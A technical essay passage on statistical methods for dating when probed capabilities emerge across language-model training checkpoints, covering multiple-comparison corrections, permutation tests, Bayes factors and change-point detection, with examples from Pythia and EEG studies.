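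BH's guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have a specific kind of positive dependence. Winkler, Taylor and colleagues (2024) explain in *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* that, under this dependence, a small p-value at a test with no true effect must not make small p-values elsewhere less likely. Checkpoints scored on the same items probably meet this condition. Benjamini and Yekutieli's variant (BY) allows any dependence, but divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For ten tests, the sum is 2.93, and checkpoints 7 to 10 pass. For 154 tests, the sum is 5.6.

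### Corrections that use shuffled labels

The remaining methods extend the permutation test from one checkpoint to the whole series, so each shuffle of the labels produces ten z-values instead of one score. The thresholds below are also invented, but would be plausible for correlated checkpoints.

The maximum-statistic correction records the highest z in each shuffled series and uses the 95th percentile of those values as the threshold for every checkpoint. If that percentile is 2.4, checkpoints 7 to 10 pass. Bonferroni would require 2.58 because it ignores the correlation between tests. Correlated tests give fewer independent chances of a false positive, and the threshold from the shuffled series accounts for this. In recordings from eight people, Groppe and colleagues ran 5,226 tests across electrodes and time points. Their maximum-statistic threshold was equivalent to a significance level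 of 0.00005 per test, about five times as lenient as Bonferroni's.

The cluster-sum method also uses the fact that real effects tend to last. The researcher picks a first threshold, such as z = 1.645, joins neighbouring checkpoints above it into clusters, and adds up the z-values in each cluster. Checkpoint 2 is a cluster by itself with a sum of 2.1, and checkpoints 5 to 10 form a cluster with a sum of 15.8. The researcher then does the same for every shuffled series and records the largest sum from each. If the 95th percentile of these largest sums is 6.5, only the second cluster is significant. Because the test applies to the whole cluster, we can conclude that at least one of its six checkpoints has an effect, but not that checkpoint 5 does.

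*The Cluster Depth Tests* (Frossard and Renaud, 2021) introduces a method for testing each position in a cluster separately. In every shuffled series, the researcher finds the clusters and records the highest z among their first members, then the highest among their second members, and so on. The researcher then compares each real value with the null distribution for its position, and further corrects for the number of positions. Suppose the thresholds are 2.3 for the first position, 2.1 for the second and 1.9 or less after that, since few chance clusters last so long. Checkpoints 2 and 5 are first members and fail because their z values, 2.1 and 1.7, are below 2.3. Checkpoint 6, a second member, passes with 2.2, and so do the rest.

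The full cluster-depth method also counts positions from the end of the cluster and keeps the larger of the two p-values. Counting from the end doesn't work for a capability that persists, because its cluster hasn't ended by the last checkpoint. Counting from the start is enough to date an onset. The method also discards any cluster that includes the first checkpoint, so it can't handle a task that is already decodable at step 0.

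Threshold-free cluster enhancement (TFCE) avoids choosing a first threshold. It gives each checkpoint t a score that combines its own height with the support of its neighbours at every height h:

TFCE(t) = ∫ e(h)^E × h^H dh, from h = 0 to h = z at checkpoint t

Here e(h) is the number of neighbouring checkpoints, including t, that form an unbroken stretch at or above h. The usual exponents are E = 0.5 and H = 2. Checkpoint 5 belongs to a stretch of seven up to a height of 0.8 and a stretch of six from there to 1.7, so its score is

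√7 × 0.8³/3 + √6 × (1.7³ − 0.8³)/3 ≈ 4.0

Checkpoint 2 has a higher z but almost no support, so it scores only 3.1. Checkpoint 6 scores 8.3 and checkpoint 9 scores 22.4. The researcher computes the same scores in each shuffled series and stores the highest score from each. The 95th percentile of these stored scores is 7, so checkpoints 6 to 10 pass.

The exponents affect how strict the correction is. In simulations with no real effect, based on brain recordings, *Cluster-based computational methods for mass univariate analyses of event-related brain potentials/fields* (Pernet, Latinus and colleagues, 2015) found that E = 0.5 gave the intended error rate and E = 1 was too strict. *On the similarities of representations in artificial and brain neural networks*, which compares the layers of a speech-recognition network with brain activity, used E = 1.

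| Method | Checkpoints declared significant |
|---|---|
| No correction | 2, 5–10 |
| Bonferroni | 8–10 |
| Holm | 7–10 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2, 6–10 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 7–10 |
| Maximum statistic | 7–10 |
| Cluster sum | the cluster 5–10 as a whole |
| Cluster depth, from the start | 6–10 |
| TFCE | 6–10 |

### Weak and strong control

A correction with weak control limits the family-wise error rate only when no checkpoint has an effect, while one with strong control limits it whichever checkpoints have effects. Researchers need strong control to date an onset because, if the model acquires the capability, the later checkpoints have real effects, and the date depends on avoiding false positives at the earlier ones.

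Bonferroni, Holm and the maximum statistic have strong control. The maximum statistic has it because its threshold comes from the highest value over all checkpoints in the shuffled data. The highest value over only the checkpoints with no effect can't be higher than the highest value over all of them, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time, whatever happens at the other checkpoints.

BH has only weak control, which can make the estimated date too early. Suppose a capability is absent from the first 34 Pythia checkpoints and so obvious in the other 120 that every test detects it. With at least 120 tests significant, the threshold rises to about 120 × 0.05/154 = 0.039. If the tests are independent, the chance of a false positive among the first 34 is about 74%, compared with 83% without correction and about 1% with Bonferroni. BH still controls the false discovery rate, because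 one or two false positives are only about 1% of roughly 121 discoveries. But all the false positives come before the true onset, and the first of them becomes the estimated date. Winkler and colleagues describe the general problem as a lack of localizing power, meaning that a limit on the false discovery rate over all tests doesn't hold within a subset of them.

Two simulations in Rousselet (2024), *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, show that the chance of a false positive at points with no effect depends on the effects at other points. The first simulation generated 20 groups of 20 observations, 10,000 times. Fifteen groups had no effect, and the effect in the other five ranged from zero to 1.2 standard deviations. The chance of at least one false positive among the fifteen rose with the effect size under both BH and BY, though BY was much stricter. Once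 BH detects all five real effects every time, that chance works out to about 20%, compared with 54% without correction. The second simulation kept the effect size fixed and added more groups with an effect, which also raised the chance.

The other simulation is closer to a series of checkpoints. Rousselet compared two conditions at 20 successive time points, with no difference at the first 15 and a difference of up to one standard deviation at the last five. As the later effect grew, false positives at the first 15 points became more common under the two false-discovery-rate methods and the cluster sum, but their rate stayed fairly stable under the maximum statistic and cluster depth.

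The false-discovery-rate methods also spread their errors evenly over the 15 points, while the cluster sum concentrated them at the point right next to the real effect. Frossard and Renaud explain that such a point has about a 5% chance of exceeding the first threshold by luck, and if it does, it joins the real cluster and becomes significant along with it. The noise in Rousselet's simulation was independent across time points. With correlated noise, several points in a row before the onset could exceed the threshold by luck, so the cluster could begin several points too early.

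Cluster depth reduces this error, but Frossard and Renaud prove strong control only if each cluster contains a single stretch of real effect. When they placed two effects one time point apart, the error rate sometimes exceeded 5%, though never 10%. A capability that appears, vanishes briefly and returns could produce this pattern. Their proof also covers t and F statistics rather than cross-validated accuracies, so anyone applying the method to probes should first check its error rate in simulated data. TFCE provides only weak control, which limits its use for dating even though it gives every point its own p-value. Its error rate in their simulations was usually near 5% and sometimes significantly higher.

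Frossard and Renaud report only small differences between methods in one real EEG recording. The cluster started at 125 milliseconds, while cluster depth supported an effect from 127 milliseconds and a stepwise relative of the maximum statistic supported one from 134. *How NOT to interpret results from a cluster-based permutation test*, a documentation page for the brain-recording analysis toolbox FieldTrip, nevertheless advises against reporting a significant cluster between two time points. It allows only the conclusion that the conditions differ somewhere in the tested range. A method's error rate does not measure how accurately it estimates an onset.

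### One shuffle for all checkpoints

To apply the maximum statistic to probes, a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Fit and score a probe at every checkpoint with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels once, so that every item has one new label.
3. Use these same new labels at every checkpoint. Refit every probe from scratch, with the same folds as before, and score it against the new labels.
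4. Store the highest score over all the checkpoints and layers in the family.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 999 stored maxima.
6. For each real score, compute the permutation p-value as for a single checkpoint, but with the stored maxima in place of the shuffled scores. The result is already corrected for the whole family.

For the cluster sum, step 4 stores the largest sum instead. The procedure has precedents in brain research. *Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea* tried ten versions of a classifier and compared each version's accuracy with the highest of ten shuffled accuracies from each of 10,000 rounds.

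If the family includes tasks with different numbers of items, raw accuracies aren't comparable, because the smallest task will produce most of the maxima. The researcher should first subtract the mean of each test's shuffled scores and divide by their standard deviation. Storing the smallest p-value instead of the highest score also makes tests comparable, but it needs more shuffles. With 154 independent tests and 999 shuffles, about 14% of the shuffled series would contain the smallest possible p-value, so no real result could be significant at the 5% level after correction.

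The third step matters most because neighbouring checkpoints have similar hidden states for the same items. If the probe at one checkpoint scores well on some shuffled labels by luck, the probe at a neighbouring checkpoint will probably score well on them too. Using the same shuffled labels at every checkpoint preserves this dependence. If the researcher drew new labels at each checkpoint, the shuffled scores would behave like independent tests. The highest of the 154 scores would then tend to be too high, making the maximum statistic too strict. Lucky scores would also rarely be neighbours, so clusters in the shuffled data would be too short and the cluster-sum test would give too many false positives.

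*Learning to Read Out* draws new labels and new splits at each of its 32 checkpoints, with 20 shuffles per category. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/21, or 0.048, so no result could survive a correction for 32 checkpoints. The paper presents these shuffles as a check on confounds such as word frequency, and they are adequate for that. A corrected test of onset would need many more shuffles, each kept fixed across checkpoints.

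The shuffling also has to happen before cross-validation, which *MVPA permutation schemes* calls the dataset-wise scheme. Relabelling each fold separately preserves less of the structure of the real data.

The null hypothesis is that the labels are exchangeable given the hidden states at all checkpoints, or roughly that no checkpoint carries any information about the labels. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) says that a test of this kind assesses whether the classifier has found "a real class structure in the data". That structure could be prompt length. If plural prompts are longer, shuffling breaks the link between label and length, so a probe that uses only length will pass the test. A probe that uses only the names in the prompts about Lisa and Jane will also pass, even at step 0.

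Testing for a gain over the untrained network therefore needs a different shuffle. In the grammar task, the researcher first averages the paired differences within each noun, which gives each noun one difference per checkpoint. The researcher then flips a coin for each noun and, on heads, reverses the sign of its differences at all checkpoints together. The average difference at each checkpoint, divided by its standard error, replaces the accuracy in step 4. Groppe and colleagues do the same with people and electrodes, reversing all of a person's differences together. With many nouns and a separate test set, the result is a good approximation, and the test requires no new probes because it reuses the existing scores.

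### The cost of shuffling and the effect of groups

Label shuffling, by contrast, requires refitting every probe for each shuffle. For one layer and one task, 154 checkpoints, five folds and 1,000 labellings (the real one and 999 shuffles) require 770,000 probe fits. At 0.05 seconds per fit, that takes about 11 hours on one processor core. Twelve layers and four tasks would take about three weeks, though the work is easy to split across cores. Choosing the penalty C by inner cross-validation, with three candidate values and three inner folds, makes the computation take ten times as long.

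The language model has to run only once per checkpoint, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the hidden states. If the probe uses ridge regression, a linear method with a similar penalty, its predictions are a fixed matrix times the labels, so the researcher can compute the matrix once and apply it to all 999 shuffles. *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging* (Winkler et al., 2016) discusses ways to use fewer shuffles, such as fitting a curve to the tail of the null distribution.

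Groppe and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that about 1,000 shuffles are enough for a test at the 5% level and 5,000 for the 1% level. For cluster methods, Pernet and colleagues found too many false positives below 600 shuffles and stable results from about 800. Applying Bonferroni to uncorrected permutation p-values would take more shuffles, at least 3,079, because with fewer the smallest possible p-value stays above 0.000325.

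Grouped items restrict the shuffling in one of two ways, which *Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls whole-block and within-block exchangeability. If all items from a document share a label, the researcher has to move labels between whole documents. If every group contains both labels, as every noun does in the grammar prompts, the researcher swaps labels within groups. In both cases, the researcher applies the same rearrangement at every checkpoint.

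Both restrictions reduce the number of possible shuffles, and *Multi-level block permutation* describes some loss of power as unavoidable. With few groups, the test can become useless. For example, six documents, three per class, allow only 20 labellings. The real labelling and the one with the classes swapped give the same accuracy, because a probe can separate the classes equally well whichever way they are named. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.1, however many sentences the documents contain.

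### Clusters on an uneven grid

Samples in a brain recording are evenly spaced, so five neighbouring points above the threshold always cover the same length of time. Pythia's five checkpoints from step 2 to step 32 span 30 steps, while the five from step 10,000 to step 14,000 span 4,000, but the cluster-sum method treats the two groups alike. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) also uses checkpoints that become sparser during training, from step 100 to step 30,800.

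A researcher can weight each checkpoint by the amount of training it represents, but the result depends on whether training is measured in steps or in doublings. In steps, the later cluster is 133 times as long as the earlier one. In doublings, the earlier cluster is about eight times as long, since it covers four and the later one covers about half of one. The doubling scale, which is logarithmic, is probably better for events near the start of training. *Learning to Read Out* also uses a logarithmic scale, to search for rapid change in windows of equal logarithmic width, such as steps 512 to 1,621. Either scale is defensible if the researcher chooses it before seeing the results.

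Even with weighting, the dependence between neighbours varies along the grid. The networks at steps 1, 2, 4 and 8 are nearly identical, so a lucky score at one will probably recur at the others and make a cluster of four. Frossard and Renaud assume that noise is stationary, meaning it behaves the same way all along the series, for both cluster depth and the older cluster methods. Shuffling the labels can still keep the overall rate of false clusters near 5% when there is no effect anywhere, because the shuffled series have the same grid. But the false clusters will mostly appear where neighbours are most alike, and real effects elsewhere will be harder to detect.

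Cluster tests also date lasting capabilities poorly. If a capability appears at step 20,000 of a Pythia run and stays, its cluster contains 124 checkpoints and will pass almost any threshold. The cluster sum is good evidence that the capability appeared at some point, which may never have been in doubt, but poor evidence of when. The maximum statistic is safer for dating on an uneven grid because it doesn't use neighbouring checkpoints.

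### Bayes factors as an alternative

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. *An Empirically Driven Guide on Using Bayes Factors for M/EEG Decoding* (Teichmann, Moerel and colleagues, 2022) recommends computing one at every time point of a decoding analysis. A factor of 10 means the observed accuracies are ten times as probable if decoding is above chance as if it is at chance, and a factor of 1/10 means the reverse.

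For a probe with k correct answers on n independent items, a simple version treats all accuracies between 0.5 and 1 as equally plausible if there is an effect:

BF = 2 × ∫ pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dp / 0.5ⁿ, from p = 0.5 to p = 1

With 100 of 200 correct, the Bayes factor is 0.09, so the data are about 11 times more likely under chance than under the alternative. This ability to provide evidence for chance is the main reason to use Bayes factors for dating, because an onset requires evidence that the capability was absent before it, and a p-value above 0.05 isn't evidence of absence. With 113 correct, the p-value is 0.04, which a single test would count as significant, but the Bayes factor is 0.9, so the data are about equally likely under both hypotheses. The Bayes factor doesn't reach 10 until 121 answers are correct.

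The result depends on the prior, the assumption about which accuracies are plausible if there is an effect. If the prior allowed only accuracies between 0.5 and 0.6, the Bayes factor for 113 correct answers would rise from 0.9 to 3.9. Teichmann and colleagues based their prior on earlier brain studies. In those studies, standardized effects as large as 0.5 had appeared even before the stimulus, when there was nothing to decode, so they count only effects above 0.5 as evidence for decoding. Their simulations showed that if the prior includes these smaller effects, it is almost impossible to find substantial evidence for chance, even when there is no effect. A researcher who probes checkpoints would need to repeat this calibration, perhaps on re-initialized networks, because the values for brain recordings come from differences between people.

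Teichmann and colleagues argue that Bayes factors need no correction for multiple tests as long as researchers read them as degrees of evidence and don't apply a threshold. The evidence at one checkpoint is indeed the same however many others are tested. But defining the onset as the first checkpoint with a Bayes factor of at least 10 applies a threshold, and any of the 154 checkpoints could cross it by chance. With 200 items per checkpoint and independent tests, this rule gives a false onset in about one in four runs that never acquire the capability. Researchers also can't multiply the Bayes factors of neighbouring checkpoints to get stronger evidence, because they come from the same items.

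A stricter threshold can restore the guarantee. If there is nothing to decode, a Bayes factor reaches any value K with probability at most 1/K, so requiring a Bayes factor of 154 × 20 = 3,080 keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. This is at least as conservative as Bonferroni. Teichmann and colleagues advise researchers who need a yes-or-no decision over many tests to report corrected p-values alongside the Bayes factors. For checkpoints, the p-values could come from the maximum statistic, and the Bayes factors could show how strong the evidence of absence is before the proposed onset.

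## Estimating the date of onset

An onset is the boundary between a stretch of training in which an effect is absent throughout and a later one in which it is present throughout. Corrected tests produce a list of checkpoints at which accuracy is significantly above chance, but the first of these isn't necessarily when the model acquired the capability. A test at one checkpoint doesn't show that the effect was absent at all earlier checkpoints or present at all later ones. The evidence for earlier absence is especially weak, because a non-significant result isn't evidence that an effect is absent.

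Rousselet points out that this way of dating also makes the error of treating the difference between a non-significant result and a significant one as if it had been tested. With 200 items and no correction, 112 correct answers give a p-value of 0.052 and 113 give 0.04. If two neighbouring checkpoints score 112 and 113, this method places the onset between them, although they differ by only one answer. A correction for multiple tests moves the threshold but does not fix this problem, even if it has strong control.

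To show that a capability is absent, a researcher has to choose the smallest accuracy that would matter, say 0.55, and show that the true accuracy is lower. With 200 items, the upper 95% confidence limit is about 0.058 above the measured accuracy, so a checkpoint that scores 0.50 has a limit of 0.558, which doesn't rule out 0.55. With 2,000 items, the limit for the same score is 0.518, which does rule it out. About 620 items would give an 80% chance of ruling out 0.55 at a checkpoint where the probe is only guessing.

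Bayes factors can also provide evidence that decoding is at chance. In *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding*, Grootswagers, Robinson and colleagues (2024) decoded the colour, contrast, orientation and stripe width of striped patterns from the EEG of 16 people. They defined the onset as the first of three consecutive time points with a Bayes factor above 10, and their plots of feature combinations mark the times when it was below 0.1. These marks show whether the period before an onset contains evidence for chance or merely too little evidence for decoding.

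### How accurately corrected tests date a simulated signal

Neuroscientists have measured these dating errors by simulating recordings with a known signal onset. Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019), in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data do not establish significance of effect*, argue that a cluster test can't establish when an effect starts, because its p-value applies to the whole cluster. In each of 10,000 simulations, they compared 50 trials of real EEG noise with 50 trials of noise plus an artificial signal, and took the first time point of the significant cluster as the onset. The most common estimate was later than the true onset, but more than 20% of the estimates were too early, and more than 10% were wrong by at least 40 milliseconds.

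It is hard to judge how bad this is without results for other methods, so Rousselet ran a similar simulation with six methods. Each of 10,000 iterations compared 50 trials of synthetic noise with 50 trials of noise plus a signal, sampled every 2 milliseconds. The signal began at 160 milliseconds, rose smoothly to a peak at 250 and ended at 342. In the table, bias is the median estimate minus the true onset, and mean error is the average absolute difference between the estimates and the true onset.

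| Method | Bias (ms) | Mean absolute error (ms) | Too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change-point detection | 24 | 24.8 | 5.6% |
| Cluster sum | 34 | 34.0 | 0.3% |
| Cluster depth, from the start | 40 | 41.5 | 3.0% |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 40 | 42.5 | 5.4% |
| Maximum statistic | 44 | 45.8 | 1.5% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 22 | 48.6 | 32.3% |

All six methods typically estimate the onset too late, because the signal starts at zero and is at first too weak to detect. Benjamini–Hochberg has the smallest bias but the largest error, since nearly a third of its estimates come before the signal begins. The maximum statistic is rarely early, as expected from strong control, but its strict threshold makes it the latest of the six. The cluster sum does better than both methods with strong control.

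The cluster sum put the onset too early more than 20% of the time in Sassenhagen and Draschkow's simulation and 0.3% of the time in Rousselet's. Sassenhagen and Draschkow used noise from a real recording and formed clusters across electrodes as well as time, while Rousselet used synthetic noise at a single electrode. A cluster that can spread across electrodes has more ways to include noise from before the onset, which may explain part of the difference. A researcher can't assume that an error rate from brain simulations holds for checkpoints.

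Change-point detection, which looks for the place where a series changes its behaviour, had about half the error of Benjamini–Hochberg. It had an advantage, though, because Rousselet set the algorithm to find exactly two changes, the start and end of the signal. With that setting, it would have returned a date even if there had been no signal. He suggests applying change-point detection only after the maximum statistic has established that there is an effect.

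More data per participant makes the estimates less late. With 150 trials per condition instead of 50, the bias of the cluster sum fell from 34 to 18 milliseconds. Adding participants reduced the variance but not the bias. Rousselet simulated groups of 20 people with true onsets between 150 and 170 milliseconds, estimated each person's onset separately and took the median. The variance of the cluster-sum estimate fell from 166 to 14, but its bias was still 34 milliseconds. By analogy, the median date from several training runs could vary little and still be late.

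Using a percentile of the individual onsets below the median can make the estimate less late. For change-point detection, the 10th percentile was almost centred on the true value. The right percentile depends on the strength and shape of the signal and on how much people differ, so a researcher would have to find it by simulating data like their own.

### Fitting one curve to the whole series

The methods in the table, apart from change-point detection, begin with a separate test at every time point. Nalborczyk and Bürkner, in *Precise temporal localisation of M/EEG effects with Bayesian generalised additive multilevel models*, fit a single smooth curve to the whole series instead, so that the data at each time point help to estimate the effect at its neighbours. The curve is a weighted sum of K simple functions of time:

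f(t) = β₁b₁(t) + β₂b₂(t) + … + β_K b_K(t)

The functions b are fixed in advance, and fitting the model estimates the weights β. A penalty on curvature keeps the curve from following every fluctuation in the noise. The model is multilevel, so it also estimates how much participants differ.

Because the model is Bayesian, fitting it produces thousands of curves that are plausible given the data. Let p be the share of these curves in which the effect at time t is above zero. The posterior odds are then p/(1 − p). In the simulation, Nalborczyk and Bürkner counted an effect as present where the odds exceeded 10, which is equivalent to p exceeding about 0.91.

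They tested the method on 10,000 simulated datasets, each with 20 participants and the same kind of signal as Rousselet's. Its onset estimates had a bias of 0.1 milliseconds and a mean absolute error of 2.8 milliseconds. Change-point detection had a bias of 5.2 milliseconds and the cluster method 6.6 milliseconds, while Holm's correction and TFCE were about 30 milliseconds late.

Nalborczyk and Bürkner's cluster bias of 6.6 milliseconds is smaller than Rousselet's 34 because the two studies estimated different things. Nalborczyk and Bürkner tested the whole group at once, so every test used data from 20 people and could detect the weak beginning of the signal. Rousselet estimated an onset from each person's 100 trials and took the median of the 20 estimates, which were late. True onsets also vary between people, so the group average starts to rise at about 150 milliseconds, when the earliest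 participants respond. This offsets some of the group test's delay relative to the nominal onset of 160.

The near-zero bias of the smooth model also depends on its settings. A higher threshold for the odds would give later dates, and Nalborczyk and Bürkner acknowledge that the best threshold and number of functions may vary between datasets. For real MEG data from 32 people reading, they raised the threshold to 20 and required decoding accuracy to exceed a margin based on the period before the stimulus. The estimated onset was then about 60 milliseconds, close to the estimates from Holm's correction, the cluster method and TFCE. Uncorrected tests and Benjamini–Hochberg detected decoding before the stimulus appeared.

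They also compared the onsets estimated from different halves of this group. For the smooth model, the cluster method and change-point detection, the estimates differed by around 1 millisecond when the halves shared nearly all their members, and by around 10 milliseconds when they shared none.

To apply the model to checkpoints, a researcher could treat runs as participants and fit the curve against the logarithm of the training step. This would require several runs to estimate how much they differ. The model also assumes gradual change, so if a capability appears suddenly between two checkpoints, the fitted curve will start rising too early.

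### Rules for dating a capability in training

Studies of checkpoints mostly use simpler rules, and these can give very different dates for the same run. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 0.50 at step 0, rises by 0.01 every 1,000 steps to 0.90 at step 40,000, and then stays there. There are 144 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 143,000. The table gives the step at which the true accuracy curve meets each rule's criterion, ignoring chance variation.

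| Rule | 200 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy passes a fixed 0.55 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| First significant checkpoint, uncorrected | 5,800 | 1,800 |
| First significant checkpoint, Bonferroni for 144 tests | 12,000 | 3,800 |
| Best split into two constant levels | 26,000 | 26,000 |
| 90% of final accuracy | 31,000 | 31,000 |

For the rules based on tests, the delay after the true start of the rise is

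delay = z / (2 × s × √n)

where z is the number of standard errors that the test requires, s is the gain in accuracy per step and n is the number of independent items. Bonferroni for 144 tests requires z = 3.39. With 200 items, accuracy must reach about 0.62, which takes 12,000 steps; with 2,000 items, it must reach 0.538, which takes 3,800. Ten times as many items cut the delay to about a third, and a rise twice as steep would halve it.

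Sampling error can shift these dates. With 200 items, one standard error is 0.035, which is as much as the model gains in 3,500 steps. If the errors were independent across checkpoints, the first significant result after Bonferroni correction would typically come near step 10,000, because each earlier checkpoint has some chance of crossing the threshold. If the error is the same at every checkpoint, the typical date stays near 12,000, but the date from any one set of items can easily be several thousand steps earlier or later.

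A fixed threshold has the advantage that the expected date doesn't depend on the number of items, but false positives are more likely with fewer items. A probe that guesses reaches 0.55 accuracy about 9% of the time with 200 items and almost never with 2,000. A threshold set at a fraction of final accuracy measures how far learning has progressed rather than when it began, and the date changes if further training improves accuracy.

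Requiring several checkpoints in a row removes isolated false positives, but it may protect little when all the checkpoints share the same items. On an uneven grid, the requirement is also stricter in some places than others. On the 32 checkpoints that *Learning to Read Out* uses, three in a row starting at step 128 cover 384 steps, while three starting at step 14,000 cover 13,000. A three-in-a-row rule can't return a date at either of the last two checkpoints, because too few later ones remain to confirm it.

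### Dating 35 word categories in Pythia

*Learning to Read Out* combines a fixed threshold with this requirement. Its categories come from WordNet, a lexical database that sorts word meanings into 45 broad groups, such as nouns for animals. The study assigned a word to a category only if at least 60% of its meanings belonged there, and kept the 35 categories with at least 20 whole-word tokens.

The study trained the probes on the model's output weights, which have one row for each token in the vocabulary. For each category, it trained a probe on two-thirds of the rows to distinguish the category's tokens from all others, then tested the probe on the remaining third. Because nearly all tokens fall outside any given category, the study used balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on the category's tokens and its accuracy on all other tokens. Random guessing would score about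 0.5 on this measure.

A category's onset is the first of three consecutive checkpoints at which balanced accuracy is at least 0.55 and at least 0.05 above its value at step 0. In Pythia-160M, median balanced accuracy rose from 0.499 to 0.874 over training. Nineteen of the 35 onsets were at step 256, and 33 categories had their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. In Pythia-1B, the onsets ranged from step 128 to step 2,000, with a median of 512.

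The threshold doesn't come from a null distribution, so the rule's false-onset rate is unknown. False onsets are most likely for the smallest categories. A category with 24 tokens has about eight in the test set, and recognising one more of them raises balanced accuracy by about 0.06, enough to cross the threshold. Each category keeps the same test tokens at all checkpoints, so a token recognised by chance at one checkpoint could also be recognised at the next two.

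The study separately compared the Pythia-160M probes with two null distributions. One came from replacing each category with random tokens of similar frequency, length and other surface properties, and the other from shuffling the labels among tokens with similar properties. Each distribution used 20 random draws per category at every checkpoint. By step 512, 33 of the 35 categories exceeded the 95th percentile of both distributions, and by step 1,000 all of them did.

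These comparisons are not corrected for testing 35 categories at 32 checkpoints. If no category were decodable, one or two would still pass one of the null distributions by chance at any given checkpoint. That is so far below 33 that the output weights almost certainly distinguished most of the categories by step 512, but the evidence for any single category's date is much weaker.

As a third control, the study trained probes only on surface properties, including a token's frequency, its length and the size of its row of output weights. The main probes had a higher median accuracy than these surface probes only from step 512 on. Some of the 19 onsets at step 256, the most common date, may therefore reflect output weights that had begun to encode how common or how long a word is, rather than what it means. The researchers ran none of these controls on Pythia-1B.

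### Change-point detection on finished runs

Change-point methods use the complete series to find the split that fits it best. In the simplest version, the series has one constant level before the change and another after it. For each possible split, the researcher computes the mean of each part and adds up the squared differences between each checkpoint's value and the mean of its part. The split with the smallest total is the estimated change point.

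This works well for a sudden jump. For a gradual rise, the best split lies somewhere in the middle of the rise, which is why the method gives step 26,000 in the example above. A model with a flat line followed by a sloping one would be better for finding where the rise begins. Any model will have a best split, even in pure noise, so the researcher needs a separate test of whether anything changed.

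*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* illustrates both problems. The researchers trained a model with Meta's OPT architecture on 100 million words and tested it on BLiMP, a benchmark that covers 67 grammatical categories. Each category has 1,000 pairs of sentences, with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence per pair. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the gap in perplexity (how poorly a model predicts a text) between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They used two methods to date the change in this gap.

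The main method, labelled CUSUM in the paper, subtracts the mean gap before each possible split from the mean gap after it and chooses the split with the largest absolute difference. It has no significance test, so it returns a date for every category. It is also unreliable if the gap widens by the same amount at each checkpoint, because the difference between the two means is then the same at every split and noise alone determines the date.

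Noise also makes dates near the ends of the series more likely, because one of the two means then comes from very few checkpoints. With 20 checkpoints and independent noise, the difference between the means is about 1.7 times as noisy for a split after the second checkpoint as for a split in the middle. The standard version of the statistic corrects for this by multiplying the difference by √(t(T − t)/T), where t is the number of checkpoints before the split and T is the total, but the paper's version omits this factor. More than a quarter of the paper's 67 dates fall at step 350, near the start of a series that runs from step 100 to step 30,800.

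The second method, from the ruptures software library, compares whole distributions rather than means and can return a result of no change. The two methods often give different results.

| Grammatical category | CUSUM | Ruptures |
|---|---|---|
| wh-island | 350 | 9,750 |
| Determiner–noun agreement 1 | 20,000 | 6,850 |
| Complex noun-phrase island | 28,000 | 9,750 |
| Causative | 30,000 | 8,200 |

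Every date estimated with ruptures is one of five steps between 3,450 and 9,750, which suggests that the search considered only some of the checkpoints. The paper chose CUSUM as its primary method after seeing the results, because CUSUM separated the types of learning curve more clearly. Clearer separation isn't evidence that the dates are right.

The paper's significance tests compare average dates between types of learning curve. Categories in which the model began with the wrong preference and later corrected it had an average CUSUM date of 20,367, compared with 7,351 for those it got right from early on (p = 0.001). The researchers defined these types by the sign of the same perplexity gap early and late in training, so the later date for the first type partly follows from the definition. Under ruptures, the averages are closer, at 6,994 and 6,234.

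Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, used a method with some protection against false changes. At each of 19 checkpoints, Rahbar trained probes on every layer of a Pythia model and fitted an S-shaped curve to accuracy across the layers. The steepness of this curve indicates whether information becomes decodable abruptly at one layer or gradually over many. Rahbar then searched the series of steepness values with an algorithm called PELT, which minimizes

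(sum of the misfit within each segment) + penalty × (number of changes)

PELT counts a change only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty. It found one change in Pythia-410M, at step 256, where average steepness rose from 39.6 to 66.0. It found none in Pythia-1.4B, where steepness reached about 291 between steps 256 and 1,000, fell to nearly zero by step 4,000 and stayed low. Rahbar thinks the extreme values are probably artefacts of fitting curves to noisy data.

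The penalty makes false changes rarer, but how rare depends on the noise in the series. Rahbar ran a control with shuffled labels, in which average steepness across 11 models fell from 113.1 to 11.8. This suggests that steepness measures something real in those models, but it doesn't test the date. Testing the date would require shuffling the labels, recomputing all 19 steepness values, running PELT on them, and repeating this many times to see how often it finds a change. Even a reliable change in steepness wouldn't be the onset of a capability, because information can become concentrated in fewer layers without the best layer becoming more accurate.

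### Reporting an interval instead of a step

A date can't be more precise than the spacing of the checkpoints. An onset at step 256 in *Learning to Read Out* means at best that the threshold was crossed after step 128 and no later than step 256. The same is true of brain recordings. In the EEG study of striped patterns, Grootswagers and colleagues report an onset for contrast of 72 milliseconds, with a 95% interval from 72 to 72. Their samples were 4 milliseconds apart, so the signal could have become decodable at any time after 68 milliseconds.

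Sampling error widens the interval further. One way to include it is to choose the accuracy that counts as having the capability, say 0.55, and test the checkpoints in a fixed order:

1. Start at the final checkpoint and test whether accuracy is above 0.55, at the 5% level. Move back one checkpoint at a time and stop at the first failure. The earliest checkpoint that passed is the upper end of the interval.
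2. Start at step 0 and test whether accuracy is below 0.55. Move forward and stop at the first failure. The last checkpoint that passed is the lower end.

Neither series of tests needs a correction for multiple comparisons, however many checkpoints there are. Going backwards, the researcher can make a false claim only if the test gives a false positive at the first checkpoint they reach where the true accuracy is 0.55 or lower. The chance of that is at most 5%, and the same reasoning applies going forwards. If the true accuracy crosses 0.55 only once, the interval therefore contains the crossing at least 90% of the time.

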